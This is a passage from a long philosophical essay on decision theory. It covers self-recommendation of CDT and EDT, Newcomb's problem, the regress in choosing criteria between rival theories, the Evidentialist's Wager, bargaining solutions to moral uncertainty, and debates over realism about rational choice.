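Pettigrew and colleagues think self-undermining disqualifies a theory. If the theory were correct, it would be irrational to choose as it recommends, even when doing so is free and the agent makes no mistakes. A defender might reply that the broker example depends on carefully chosen odds. To address this objection, Pettigrew and colleagues tested one leading theory of risk on a wide range of randomly drawn decisions. In every version they tried, the agent preferred to choose with a somewhat different attitude to risk from its own. They don't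 have a general proof, so someone could still hold that the uncertainty people actually face doesn't cause this problem.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

CDT seems to fail the test in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that follows it would want to commit to one-boxing before the prediction. Suppose someone offers the agent a pill that will make it one-box. Taking the pill causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to stop choosing as CDT recommends.

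Pettigrew and colleagues don't count this against CDT in the same way, because the pill changes what the predictor puts in the box and so gives the agent a better decision to face later. The investor's instructions changed neither the chance of being offered the investments nor what the investments would pay. On this view, a theory should recommend itself only when the choice of strategy neither influences later decisions nor provides evidence about them.

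MacAskill reaches a similar result by separating a standard for acts from a decision procedure. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Likewise, CDT can be the right standard for acts even if an agent would do better not to use it. He proposes applying CDT to everything an agent might choose, including its character. Being a one-boxer is then the right disposition to acquire before the prediction, even though one-boxing is the wrong act. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different.

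Critics reply that the procedure a CDT agent would adopt is arbitrary. An agent that redesigns itself on Monday will one-box if a predictor examines it on Tuesday but two-box if she examined it on Sunday, and critics see no principled reason for the date to matter. A defender of CDT can say that the date matters because a change made on Monday cannot affect Sunday's prediction, so the dispute about the redesign repeats the original dispute about the boxes.

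If the test does apply to such cases, it conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent who obeys that principle takes both, even when the agent can see the million. Before the prediction, the same agent would expect to do far better as someone who leaves the $1,000. So a theory that values commitments by their expected payoff can't satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and still approve of itself here. This is a problem for both EDT and CDT. One participant in the debate thinks that violating Guaranteed Payoffs is the worse failing, but admits to having only an intuition to support this.

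### Whether self-approval selects one theory

Passing the self-approval test doesn't show that a theory is correct. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that a theory that permits every act also permits the use of itself. Maximin fails the test for sure losses because it rejects both tennis tickets, yet Pettigrew reports that it sometimes recommends itself. If every combination of decision and state is possible, a strategy's worst case is the worst outcome it allows in any decision. Maximin makes the worst outcome in each decision as good as possible, so no other strategy has a better worst case.

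Theories that allow an agent more than one probability for the same event get a mixed result. Suppose an agent regards 40% and 60% as the two reasonable probabilities for an event and can't decide between them. It might have to choose between £10 for certain and £20 if the event happens, or between £10 for certain and £20 if it doesn't. A common rule for such agents permits any option that is best according to at least one of their probabilities, so it permits either option in each choice. But suppose the agent plans ahead, thinking it could face either choice and treating the event as independent of which one it faces. The same rule, applied to plans covering both choices, then forbids taking the £10 in both. At 40%, the bet against the event has an expected value of £12, and at 60%, the bet on the event does, so neither probability makes that plan best. The agent has to plan as though it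 had settled on one probability, although the rule doesn't determine which. This removes some of the freedom that Clifton and DiGiovanni described.

Savage's theory passes the self-approval test, but the proof covers only cases where the states don't depend on the acts, causally or evidentially. CDT and EDT agree in those cases, so the proof doesn't apply where they disagree. Pettigrew left open whether the causal and evidential versions recommend themselves there. An updateless theory of the kind Demski defends passes easily if the agent judges strategies by its original prior, because the theory requires choosing the best strategy by that prior.

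The proof also works for every prior, so agents with different priors would each approve of their own way of choosing. Pettigrew imagines Verity, who puts the probability that the tennis player will win at 1/3 and doesn't know what price she will be offered for a bet. If every price is equally likely, she would let someone else decide for her only if they also maximised expected utility and put the probability at 1/3. Someone who put it at 1/2 would require the other person to put it at 1/2 too. In the same way, an A who gives B a 10% chance of claiming 5 would want a representative who claims 6.25, and an A who gives it a 50% chance would want one who claims 5.

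## The regress in choosing a theory by a theory

When A follows CDT and B follows EDT, each can find a test that its own theory passes, as the game-show contestants Chloe and Erica did when they compared winnings. A and B could go on to ask which comparison is the right one, but they would need some way to judge comparisons, and they might disagree about that as well. The difficulty has four steps:

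1. To choose between two theories of rational choice, A and B need a criterion.
2. Any such criterion is itself a standard of choice, because it determines which of several options (in this case theories) they should pick.
3. An agent who disputes a theory can also dispute a criterion that favours it.
4. To settle a dispute about the criterion, A and B need a further criterion, to which steps 2 and 3 apply again.

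So no criterion is certain to end the dispute. Step 3 is fairly modest, since an agent who can dispute a criterion may not want to. For example, A and B might both reject any theory whose followers have cyclical preferences, which would rule out some theories. The regress concerns whatever disagreement remains after they apply every criterion they share.

### One agent in doubt, two agents in dispute

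Philosophers have mostly studied a version of this problem with only one agent. Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants a rule for acting despite that doubt. Under one such rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the theory it thinks most probable. Under another, the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons to choose an option, averaged over the theories and weighted by the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in each. These second-order rules can conflict. An agent who is unsure which of them is right seems to need a third-order rule, and so on without end.

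Tarsney turns this into an argument about what gives a norm its authority. Suppose norms apply only to agents who believe them to a sufficient degree, a view he calls internalism. An option is rationally permissible only if some true norm permits it and applies to the agent. Under internalism, if the agent has any credence in a rival norm that forbids the option, the norm permitting it doesn't apply unless some higher-order norm takes account of that doubt and does apply. But a reasonable agent has at least a little doubt at every order, so the agent is never permitted to do anything.

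Tarsney finds this conclusion unacceptable, even for an ideal agent who can reason without limit and without time or effort. He therefore rejects internalism and concludes that at least one norm binds agents whether or not they believe it.

A and B can disagree even when neither is in doubt, since A may be certain of CDT and B certain of EDT. Certainty would therefore end the regress for one agent but not for the two of them. Like Tarsney's agent, they need a higher-order rule, but they need it to persuade each other rather than to act rationally while in doubt.

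Tarsney's last step doesn't carry over to bargaining agents. He can reject a premise because it implies that a perfect reasoner could never rationally do anything, which is absurd. It isn't absurd for two agents never to agree on a criterion, because each can still act on its own standard, even if both end up with nothing.

In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) describes a version of the regress that involves many people. They disagree about which moral decisions an AI system should make and about which methods would produce the right ones. Robinson argues that designers who try to avoid arbitrary choices then face a regress much like the uncertain agent's, and that the existing strategies stop it at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

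### Norms that bind whatever anyone believes

Externalism, the view that Tarsney's argument supports, leaves open which norms bind people regardless of their beliefs. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think the true first-order norms do. On their view, someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should do what the true one requires. Nobody needs a higher-order rule, so the regress doesn't start.

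The drawback is that someone can have excellent reasons for a belief and still be wrong to act on it. In Tarsney's example, eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater than any other diet, so even someone who has met compelling arguments that eating it is seriously wrong ought to eat it. Similarly, if CDT is correct, B ought to take both of Newcomb's boxes, however good B's reasons for accepting EDT are.

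Weatherson replies that nobody can avoid this problem entirely. Every theory has to apply to people who doubt it, so "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Tarsney agrees, arguing that the requirements of rationality, whatever they are, apply to everyone, including people who are mistaken about them.

But Tarsney would give this status to only one norm, a version of the enkratic principle, which requires an agent's choices to fit its beliefs about what it has reason to do. For simplicity, he works with a formulation that requires maximising expected choiceworthiness, though he is inclined towards a different one. An agent who is unsure which moral theory is correct can follow this norm without first settling any doubts about it, so the regress stops at the second order.

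An agent may have heard compelling arguments against the norm and be nearly certain that it is false. It seems odd that rationality would still require the agent to follow it. Tarsney replies that rationality means fitting one's choices to one's beliefs about what matters, and that being rational is important only because it generally helps people do what they have reason to do. He accepts that, on this view, the norms of rationality cannot guide someone who is unsure about rationality itself.

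That is a serious limitation for A and B, because they disagree about rationality itself. The version Tarsney works with tells them to maximise an expected value, but CDT and EDT calculate expected value with different probabilities. Externalism might explain how an uncertain agent can act rationally, but it gives A and B no way to find out which of them should change.

### Certainty, or something close to it

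An agent who is certain of a norm at some order doesn't need a norm above it. Someone could therefore try to stop the regress by holding that rationality requires certainty about its own requirements. Tarsney mentions this option but doesn't find it promising. Decision theory is so hard that most people who have thought carefully about it are uncertain, and they would all count as irrational. The proposal also fails to settle a dispute between agents who are certain of different theories, because it implies that at least one of them is at fault but not which one.

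A less demanding option is to let an agent act on a norm once its credence in it passes some threshold, such as 95%. Anyone who disputes the norm can dispute the threshold too, and A and B might each be 95% confident in their own theory.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli distinguishes conscious doubt from doubt that only means a person wouldn't bet their life on the matter. He is uncertain in the second sense about what the strings on a guitar are, but he can play a chord without wondering about it. Someone who acts on a norm without consciously doubting it is still in some sense guided by it.

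Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, but not why ignoring the doubt isn't reckless. He tentatively thinks that some leap of faith is unavoidable, and that a leap about a higher-order rule is better than one about an ordinary moral rule. His distinction is little help in a dispute, because B's objections would make A conscious of its doubts.

### Fixed points

The regress would also be harmless if, from some order onwards, every norm in which the agent has any credence permitted the same options. The agent could then choose one of those options without deciding which norm is correct.

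Philip Trammell proved that the values an agent's norms assign to an option must converge under certain conditions, which Tarsney summarises. The agent must have credence in only finitely many norms at each order. Each norm must be cardinal, meaning that it assigns options numerical values whose differences are meaningful, and complete, meaning that it assigns a value to every option. Each must also be compromising, meaning that the value it assigns to an option lies strictly between the lowest and highest values from the norms one order below, unless those norms all assign the same value.

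A small example shows how this works. Suppose two standards each assign weights to both of them. Standard 1 gives each a weight of 0.5, while standard 2 gives 0.7 to standard 1 and 0.3 to itself. They now disagree about whether standard 1 should get 0.5 or 0.7, so each standard averages those two figures using its own weights. Standard 1 gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, and standard 2 gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56. Repeating the step produces these figures:

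| Round | Weight on standard 1, according to standard 1 | Weight on standard 1, according to standard 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.588 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.584 | 0.5824 | 0.0016 |

The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size in each round. To find where the weights end up, let w be the final weight on standard 1. It must equal the weight that the two standards give to standard 1 when they are themselves weighted by w and 1 − w:

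w = 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w).

This gives 1.2w = 0.7, so w = 7/12, or about 0.583. If standard 1 is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and standard 2 is the Nash solution, A gets 5 units plus 7/12 of the disputed 1.25, or about 5.73, and B gets about 4.27.

Trammell's theorem is about the value of an act, but the same reasoning applies to a weight. The example meets his conditions because there are two standards, both always give numbers on the same scale, and an average with positive weights lies strictly between the numbers it averages.

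These conditions alone guarantee agreement only if the hierarchy continues past all the finite orders. Trammell needs further assumptions to get a limit from the sequence of finite orders. It is enough that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the results, and that the agent treats doubt the same way at every order. The example also meets these assumptions, since it uses the same averages in every round.

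The result changes if standard 1 gives standard 2 no weight. Standard 1 then puts its own weight at 1 in every round, while the figure from standard 2 rises from 0.7 to 0.91 to 0.973 and approaches 1, so standard 1 ends up with all the weight. Standard 1 isn't compromising, because 1 is the highest value at the order below, so the example no longer meets Trammell's conditions. The weights still converge, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if standard 2 gave standard 1 a weight of only 0.01, standard 1 would end up with all the weight, although the figure from standard 2 would take about 70 rounds to pass one half.

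If each standard gives the other no weight, the two figures stay at 1 and 0 forever. The conditions fail again, and this time the weights don't converge.

Fixed points may help a single agent whose weights reflect its honest doubts, but bargainers have a reason to misstate theirs. If A raises the weight that its standard gives itself from 0.5 to 0.9 and B changes nothing, the final weight on A's standard rises from 7/12 to 7/8, and A gets about 6.09 units. B has the same incentive. If both claim complete confidence, their original disagreement about which standard to use remains.

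Even honest bargainers might have no suitable weights to report. CDT and EDT rank acts, but neither specifies how much the other should count. The test of self-approval doesn't supply a compromise, since someone who maximises expected utility may approve only of decision-makers who share their probabilities. Tarsney points out that My Favourite Theory involves no compromise, and that many moral theories don't give numerical values. A or B could also reject repeated averaging as a procedure.

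### The Evidentialist's Wager

An agent might also be able to choose between CDT and EDT without deciding which is more likely to be correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that because more is at stake if EDT is correct, an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends even if it has much more credence in CDT.

Their main case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain medicine. One box always holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Under EDT, taking only that box saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only that box.

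The agent probably also has many counterparts, because in a very large universe, or over a long future, many people who reason in similar ways will face similar problems. The agent's choice is evidence about what they will choose but has no effect on it, so each counterpart raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

Suppose the agent has only 1% credence in EDT and maximises expected value across the two theories. One-boxing then has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, against 0.99 for two-boxing. To make the two options equal, the agent's counterparts must multiply the stakes under EDT by 11.25. If the agent's one-boxing makes each counterpart one percentage point more likely to one-box, 1,025 counterparts are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

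The argument assumes that an agent should hedge, which means giving up a little according to a theory it thinks likely in order to gain a lot according to one it thinks less likely. In one of the cases that MacAskill and colleagues use to support this, one box is known to be empty, and the other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. CDT is indifferent between taking that box alone and taking both, while EDT favours taking it alone by $980,000. Someone with 90% credence in CDT still seems to have a good reason to take only that box. They would have no such reason if CDT were correct and only the correct theory counted.

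In another case, a book arrives from the year 10,000 that sets out the correct decision theory clearly enough to convince every reader. Reading it costs $5, and ten lives may depend on the choice of boxes. Refusing to pay seems reckless, yet followers of EDT and CDT would do better to keep the $5 and choose as their theory already recommends, which is one box for EDT and both for CDT. Paying makes sense only for someone whose choices take account of their uncertainty about the theories.

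To hedge, the agent must also be able to compare the stakes under one theory with those under the other. Tarsney's norm faces a similar difficulty with moral theories, and he concedes that doubts about how to put them on one scale could restart the regress. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories. If V(O) is the value of outcome O, the expected values of an act a are:

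EDT: Σ P(O | a) × V(O)

CDT: Σ P(if a were done, O would occur) × V(O).

The two theories use different probabilities, but a decision theory does not prescribe what the agent should value. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the same V in both formulas, which lets them compare 8.8 lives with one.

Critics can object that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues compare the objection to a known problem with two moral theories, one that ranks outcomes by total welfare and one by average welfare. Suppose we fix the scale so that the theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person. In a world with a million people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare then counts a million times more under the total view, so the total view nearly always determines the choice. Many people would conclude that we chose the wrong scale.

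MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. In their example, an agent will give its winnings to charity, while an evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and will give its winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The agent stands to gain $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT, because one-boxing is also evidence that the twin will do well. But they think such cases are rare, which leaves much of the objection standing. A theory to which the agent gives 1% credence would still determine most of its choices. If the universe is infinite, any credence above zero would have this effect under at least one leading way of comparing infinite worlds. They don't endorse that method over its rivals. They say that every view on the matter has grave problems, and that this one conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better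 for someone and worse for nobody.

Another criticism is that some people may tend to choose the opposite of what the agent chooses. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance between similar and opposite choosers would be a remarkable coincidence. If the opposite choosers outnumber the similar ones, EDT itself recommends two-boxing, and the stakes are still higher under EDT.

The regress is a more basic problem for the wager, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. Hedging requires a second-order rule, and My Favourite Theory is a rival rule under which someone with 99% credence in CDT takes both boxes. They don't think an agent should give that rule zero credence, so the agent needs a third-order rule to choose between it and hedging. They call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. The second-order rule could also be causal or evidential,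 so agents who agree to hedge could still disagree about which version to use, as they did about the original theories.

The wager might persuade A if A has some credence in EDT, agrees to hedge and cares what happens to its counterparts. If A is certain of CDT or wants only its own share of the ten units, it has no reason to be persuaded.

### Bargaining between theories

Hedging in this way depends on a common scale, but scale-invariant bargaining solutions such as Nash's do not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore this alternative. They treat the moral theories that an agent is unsure about as if they were bargainers. With credences p₁ and p₂ in two theories, the agent picks the option that maximises

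(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's values according to the theories and d₁ and d₂ are their values at the disagreement point. This is the Nash solution with an exponent for each credence.

A person who is unsure between two moral theories might face options with the same pairs of values as A and B's ten-unit problem. With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the person should choose (5, 5) under the Nash solution. If their credence in the first theory rises to 70%, they should choose (7, 3). But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, equal credences lead to (6.25, 3.75). The person therefore has to choose between the two solutions before the theories can bargain, which is the same choice A and B were stuck on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adopt the Nash solution as the standard one and leave its rivals aside.

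They also have to choose a disagreement point, because there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. One suggestion is to give each theory the lowest value it could get from any option. In the ten-unit problem this is (0, 0), which leads to (5, 5). Another is to use the lowest values among only the Pareto-optimal options, which gives (4, 0) and leads to (7, 3). The choice of disagreement point makes a bigger difference than the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

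Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, base the disagreement point on property rights. Each theory gets a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it, and can spend that share as it likes if there is no deal. In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and a theory that condemns creating anyone. Left to themselves, the theories would spend half her savings on fertility treatment and half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Let f, c and m be the fractions that Jane gives to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The values of her donations under the two theories are

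10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a deal, both values are zero. The product of the gains is greatest when Jane spends everything on malaria nets, which is worth 3 under each theory.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer as the Nash solution here because the problem is symmetric. In other cases the two differ, and Jane would need a reason to prefer one. Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt the Nash solution because of its axioms, which they call plausible. Wanting to avoid a common scale doesn't favour the Nash solution, since both solutions are scale invariant. Someone who prefers individual monotonicity to Nash's contraction independence could reject the Nash solution and accept the rest of their theory.

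The result can also depend on which decisions the theories bargain over together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One of her theories gives most weight to the donation, and the other gives most weight to not killing. If they bargain over both decisions at once, the outcome follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight. If they bargain over the decisions separately, the Nash solution is a coin toss each time.

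Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the theories should bargain over all the plans Jenny can decide on now, which here means both decisions together. They think this principle is well motivated, but it is another thing the parties must accept before they begin.

Bargaining therefore can't provide a neutral way to choose a bargaining solution. Meta-bargaining rules, which take the parties' favoured solutions as inputs, face the same difficulty if A and B disagree about which rule to use. This difficulty doesn't count against bargaining as a method for someone who has already accepted a solution and a disagreement point.

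### Whether a theory could still be correct

The regress leaves open whether any decision theory is correct, because its premises concern what agents can dispute, and an agent can dispute a truth. Tarsney compares the problem to a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument and then asks Achilles to add the rule of inference as a premise. The expanded argument relies on a rule too, so the tortoise asks for that one as well, and so on without end. Achilles can't force the tortoise to accept the conclusion, even though the original argument was valid.

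The comparison isn't exact, because Carroll's tortoise doesn't doubt the rule, while A and B doubt each other's theories. Still, someone's refusal to accept a conclusion isn't evidence that it is false. Inferring from the regress that there is no correct theory requires a further premise, such as that facts about rationality must be provable to anyone who doubts them. An externalist would reject that premise.

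The regress also does not show that some theory is correct. Tarsney uses it to argue that at least one norm binds everyone, but his argument assumes that agents can sometimes choose rationally. Someone who thinks there are no facts about rationality would deny that assumption and so need not accept his conclusion.

The regress does mean that there is no guarantee a correct theory can be justified to someone who rejects it. A might still change its mind, perhaps because CDT conflicts with something it believes more firmly, but B can't count on finding such a conflict. Suppose EDT is correct. On the earlier figures, where A's firmness is evidence that B will be firm too, A ought to claim 5, and B is right to call a claim of 6.25 irrational. But A can reject the criterion behind any argument B gives for this, and by A's own standard 6.25 is still the better claim.

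## Whether there is a fact to find, and whether reasoners converge on it

Supposing that EDT is correct assumes that a decision theory can be correct. Realists about rationality accept this assumption. Anti-realists think a decision theory is a tool, which can suit a purpose but can't be true, or an expression of what somebody endorses. Others think CDT, EDT and LDT don't compete, because they answer different questions. A and B need to know which of these views is right, and whether a fact about rational choice, if there is one, would help them.

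### The comparison with mathematics and chemistry

Realists can start from arithmetic, where a person and a pocket calculator use quite different methods but each sum has only one right answer. Some defenders of LDT think that choosing is similar, so whether a method of choosing works correctly doesn't depend on whether it runs in a brain or on a chip. Realists can add that some choices look like plain mistakes rather than unusual tastes, as when an agent with cyclical preferences pays $2 to end up with something it could have had for free.

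A reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* questioned even this example. Suppose someone buys a used sedan for $10,000, trades it plus $5 for a motorcycle, trades that plus $5 for a sports car, and sells the sports car for $9,995. They lost $15, but they got to drive three vehicles. If people can also care about how they choose, for example by preferring simple or cautious methods, the best method may differ from person to person. A realist can accept this and say the facts about rational choice depend on what the agent values. CDT and EDT would still give different answers for an agent who cares only about money.

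Another reader compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Alchemists, cooks and metalworkers each thought about materials in a way that was useful for some purposes, and they might have concluded that no way was best. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules, and their account was far more accurate than any before it. Decision theorists have already made comparable advances with probability theory, expected utility theory and Nash equilibrium, so they may make more.

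The history of chemistry shows that a field can look hopelessly divided shortly before somebody unifies it. But people could test chemistry by whether it helped them predict and make materials. One reader thought the comparison fits decision theory only if its purpose is also practical, such as building useful agents. People who argue about whether evidential decision theory requires them to cooperate with strangers in distant universes seem to be looking instead for an independent fact about what is rational.

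Mathematics is a closer comparison because mathematicians don't rely on experiments either. They have proved, for instance, that only the Nash solution satisfies Nash's axioms. But this is a fact about what follows from the axioms, and A rejects one of them. Settling the dispute would require a further fact about which axioms to accept.

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics has facts of that kind. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, about 38% of those who gave an opinion thought the hypothesis nevertheless has a determinate truth value, 29% thought it doesn't, and the rest gave other answers. A realist could likewise hold that one of CDT and EDT is correct even if nothing both sides accept implies which.

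### What "better" could mean

The main argument of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* starts from the definition that one decision theory is better than another if the choices it recommends lead to better outcomes. To apply this definition, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent's choice depends on its physical makeup, so we also have to specify what else would have been different.

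The post lists eight ways to do this. We could imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the boxes by then, so taking both wins $1,000 more and CDT does better. Or we could compare people who actually take one box with people who take both, and then EDT does better. We could also compare agents who adopt different theories, programmers who build different theories into their software, or programmers who merely believe different theories. These comparisons can also give different results, since a predictor could punish agents who reason with CDT but not agents who happen to choose as CDT recommends.

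The post argues that once we pick one of these comparisons, there is nothing left to debate. By definition, CDT gives the best results if choices are small miracles. Asking which theory is best without picking a comparison is like asking which programming language is best without saying what the program is for.

A realist can reply that a word with eight possible meanings might still have one that matters most. The post allows for this and claims only a strong presumption against realism. It adds that even if philosophers found a precise standard in the way everyone uses "better", they would have learned nothing important about choice, only something about English. That seems too quick, because realists don't usually think they are studying a word. They could say that only one of the eight comparisons bears on what an agent has reason to do, but they would then need an argument for that comparison,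 and the regress over criteria would begin again.

The post also points out that nobody asks which mathematical model of computation is the true one. A reader answered that mathematicians can still prove that some models are more powerful than others, and that decision theories might have a similar ranking. However, decision theorists lack the kind of agreed standard that computer scientists use to compare the power of models. A ranking by results would have no theory at the top, because no theory does best on every problem.

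If anti-realism is true, A and B can still disagree without either being wrong about a fact. When A calls 6.25 the rational claim, A is endorsing that claim, and B is endorsing a different one, much as two friends might want to go to different concerts. They could still ask which standard would serve a purpose they share, such as avoiding a breakdown in bargaining.

### Acts, policies and agents

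The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks much of the dispute between academic decision theorists and supporters of LDT is about words. In his view, the two groups have different projects and mean different things by "right". He expects most followers of CDT to agree that they should, if they could, stop doing what is right and become the kind of person they want to be. This is close to MacAskill's distinction between the right act and the right disposition.

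A related proposal lets academic decision theorists define "rational" and treats LDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who expects a blackmailer to predict their response should commit in advance to not paying, if they can. The proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who keeps that commitment acts as FDT recommends without having to believe that a choice can alter a past prediction. The stranded traveller who has reached town can admit that paying the driver is irrational by then and pay anyway, out of loyalty to the earlier plan.

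This makes some of FDT's advice easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why someone who never made the commitment should act as though they had. Whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is an empirical question.

Some supporters of updateless theories reject the compromise. They argue, partly from the nature of agency, that an agent's decisions should all serve the same ends, as an animal's heart, teeth and instincts do. The best advice for each decision taken separately is therefore bad advice if the resulting decisions together defeat the agent's own purposes. On this view, whether an act is right depends on whether it belongs to a good policy.

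A second argument concerns which problems an agent can face. We can treat a decision problem as a procedure that takes in an agent's way of choosing and returns a result. Newcomb's problem works for any agent, because the predictor can respond to whatever the agent would do. The smoking case doesn't work for an agent that knows it follows CDT, because that agent will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so the statistics linking smoking to the gene can't apply to it. We miss this difference if we consider only a single act, because the description of the agent's beliefs at that moment is coherent in both cases.

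The argument raises a problem for updateless theories. To judge a whole policy, an agent needs the prior it would have used before learning anything, and it isn't clear what that prior is for a real person. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus information about causes. A follower of CDT can also deny that the separate decisions conflict. The traveller has the same aims in town as in the desert, but in town there is no longer a rescue to secure.

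Even if the theories answer different questions, an agent still has to decide which question to act on. When B has irrevocably claimed 5, claiming 5 may be A's best act even though claiming 6.25 is part of A's best policy. Both answers could be correct, but A can submit only one claim. The other side may also notice which answer A acts on, as the twin in a prisoner's dilemma would.

### Huttegger's reconciliation of CDT and EDT

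A more technical attempt at reconciliation leaves the question alone and tries to show that EDT and CDT give the same answer. Huttegger (2023) argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that an agent who follows EDT will take both of Newcomb's boxes if it thinks long enough and knows itself well enough.

The argument develops the tickle defence, in which a smoker who notices the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the gene by smoking. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey applied this idea to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's success depends on the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent who knows them already has all the evidence its choice would provide, so it should treat the contents of the opaque box as independent of that choice.

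Let p₁ be the probability that the opaque box contains the million given that the agent takes one box, and p₂ the probability given that it takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT favours taking one box only when p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001.

Brian Skyrms had modelled how an agent might get there, and found that it could get stuck. In his model, the agent keeps shifting towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. The advantage of taking one box is large while the agent is undecided, but disappears as it becomes certain of what it will do. An undecided agent therefore starts to favour one box, then stops when the two acts have equal value. If it became any surer of taking one box, taking both would look better and it would shift back. Only an agent that was nearly certain of taking both boxes at the start ends up taking them.

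Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking when the two acts look equally good. Its choice is still somewhat correlated with the contents of the box, so it may have more to learn about itself. In his model, reflection keeps closing the gap between p₁ and p₂ even at that point. An agent that starts with p₁ at 0.9 and p₂ at 0.1 first moves towards taking one box. Once the gap drops below 0.001, it starts moving towards taking both, and it ends up certain to do so.

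The model assumes that reflection can remove the correlation, and Huttegger accepts that it sometimes can't. The predictor may know something about how the agent makes decisions that the agent can't find out. Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking integrity, because something other than its beliefs, its desires and the rule it accepts influences its choice. EDT and CDT can still conflict for such an agent.

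That exception may be large. With the usual prizes, the predictor only has to know the agent better than the agent knows itself by enough to keep the gap above a tenth of a percentage point. In response to the earlier argument, David Lewis had objected that a decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know themselves. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the theories at their best, and that CDT also requires knowledge that real agents may lack, such as which causal relationships matter. This comparison is fair, but B can't assume that A has such complete self-knowledge.

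The reconciliation also wouldn't determine what A should claim. On the earlier figures, A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will claim 5, or 40% given that A claims 6.25. If reflection made these two probabilities equal, CDT and EDT would recommend the same claim, but it would be 6.25 if the shared probability were below 20% and 5 if it were above. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever value the two probabilities share.

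### What a fact would give a bargainer

Suppose the realists are right, and the Nash solution is the correct way to divide the ten units. B's claim of 5 is then the rational one, and A is mistaken. So far this makes no difference to the bargaining. If A thinks B will probably give way, A still claims 6.25, and if B holds firm they both get nothing.

A fact can affect the outcome only through what the agents believe. If B discovers it but A does not accept it, B may become more determined to claim 5, which makes a breakdown more likely and does not settle the bargain. If A accepts it too and expects B to act on it, A may come to think that B is more than 20% likely to claim 5, in which case A should also claim 5. A's reason would then be its prediction about B, so a false proof that both agents accepted would have the same effect.

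Suppose A knows the Nash solution is correct but also knows that B is timid and will settle for 3.75. A can get 1.25 units more by ignoring the correct division. If the fact is about which claim best serves A's own ends, A has a motive to act on it, but that claim is 6.25, not the Nash solution's 5. If the fact is about how the units ought to be divided, A can accept it and still not care. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act morally right and have no motive to do it, and the same question arises for judgments about the right way to divide ten units. In the 2020 survey, 41% thought moral judgments necessarily motivate and 39% thought they don't.

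A would also have a reason to look for faults in any proof that would leave it 1.25 units worse off. B might have trouble telling whether A's objections were honest, particularly if the proof was difficult. A fact would be most useful to them if they both learned it before they knew which of them would lose by it.

### Opinion among philosophers

If there is a fact about Newcomb's problem and careful thought tends to reveal it, people who study the problem should move towards agreement. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers about it in 2009 and again in 2020:

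| Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, selected departments | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
| 2020, all departments | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.2% |

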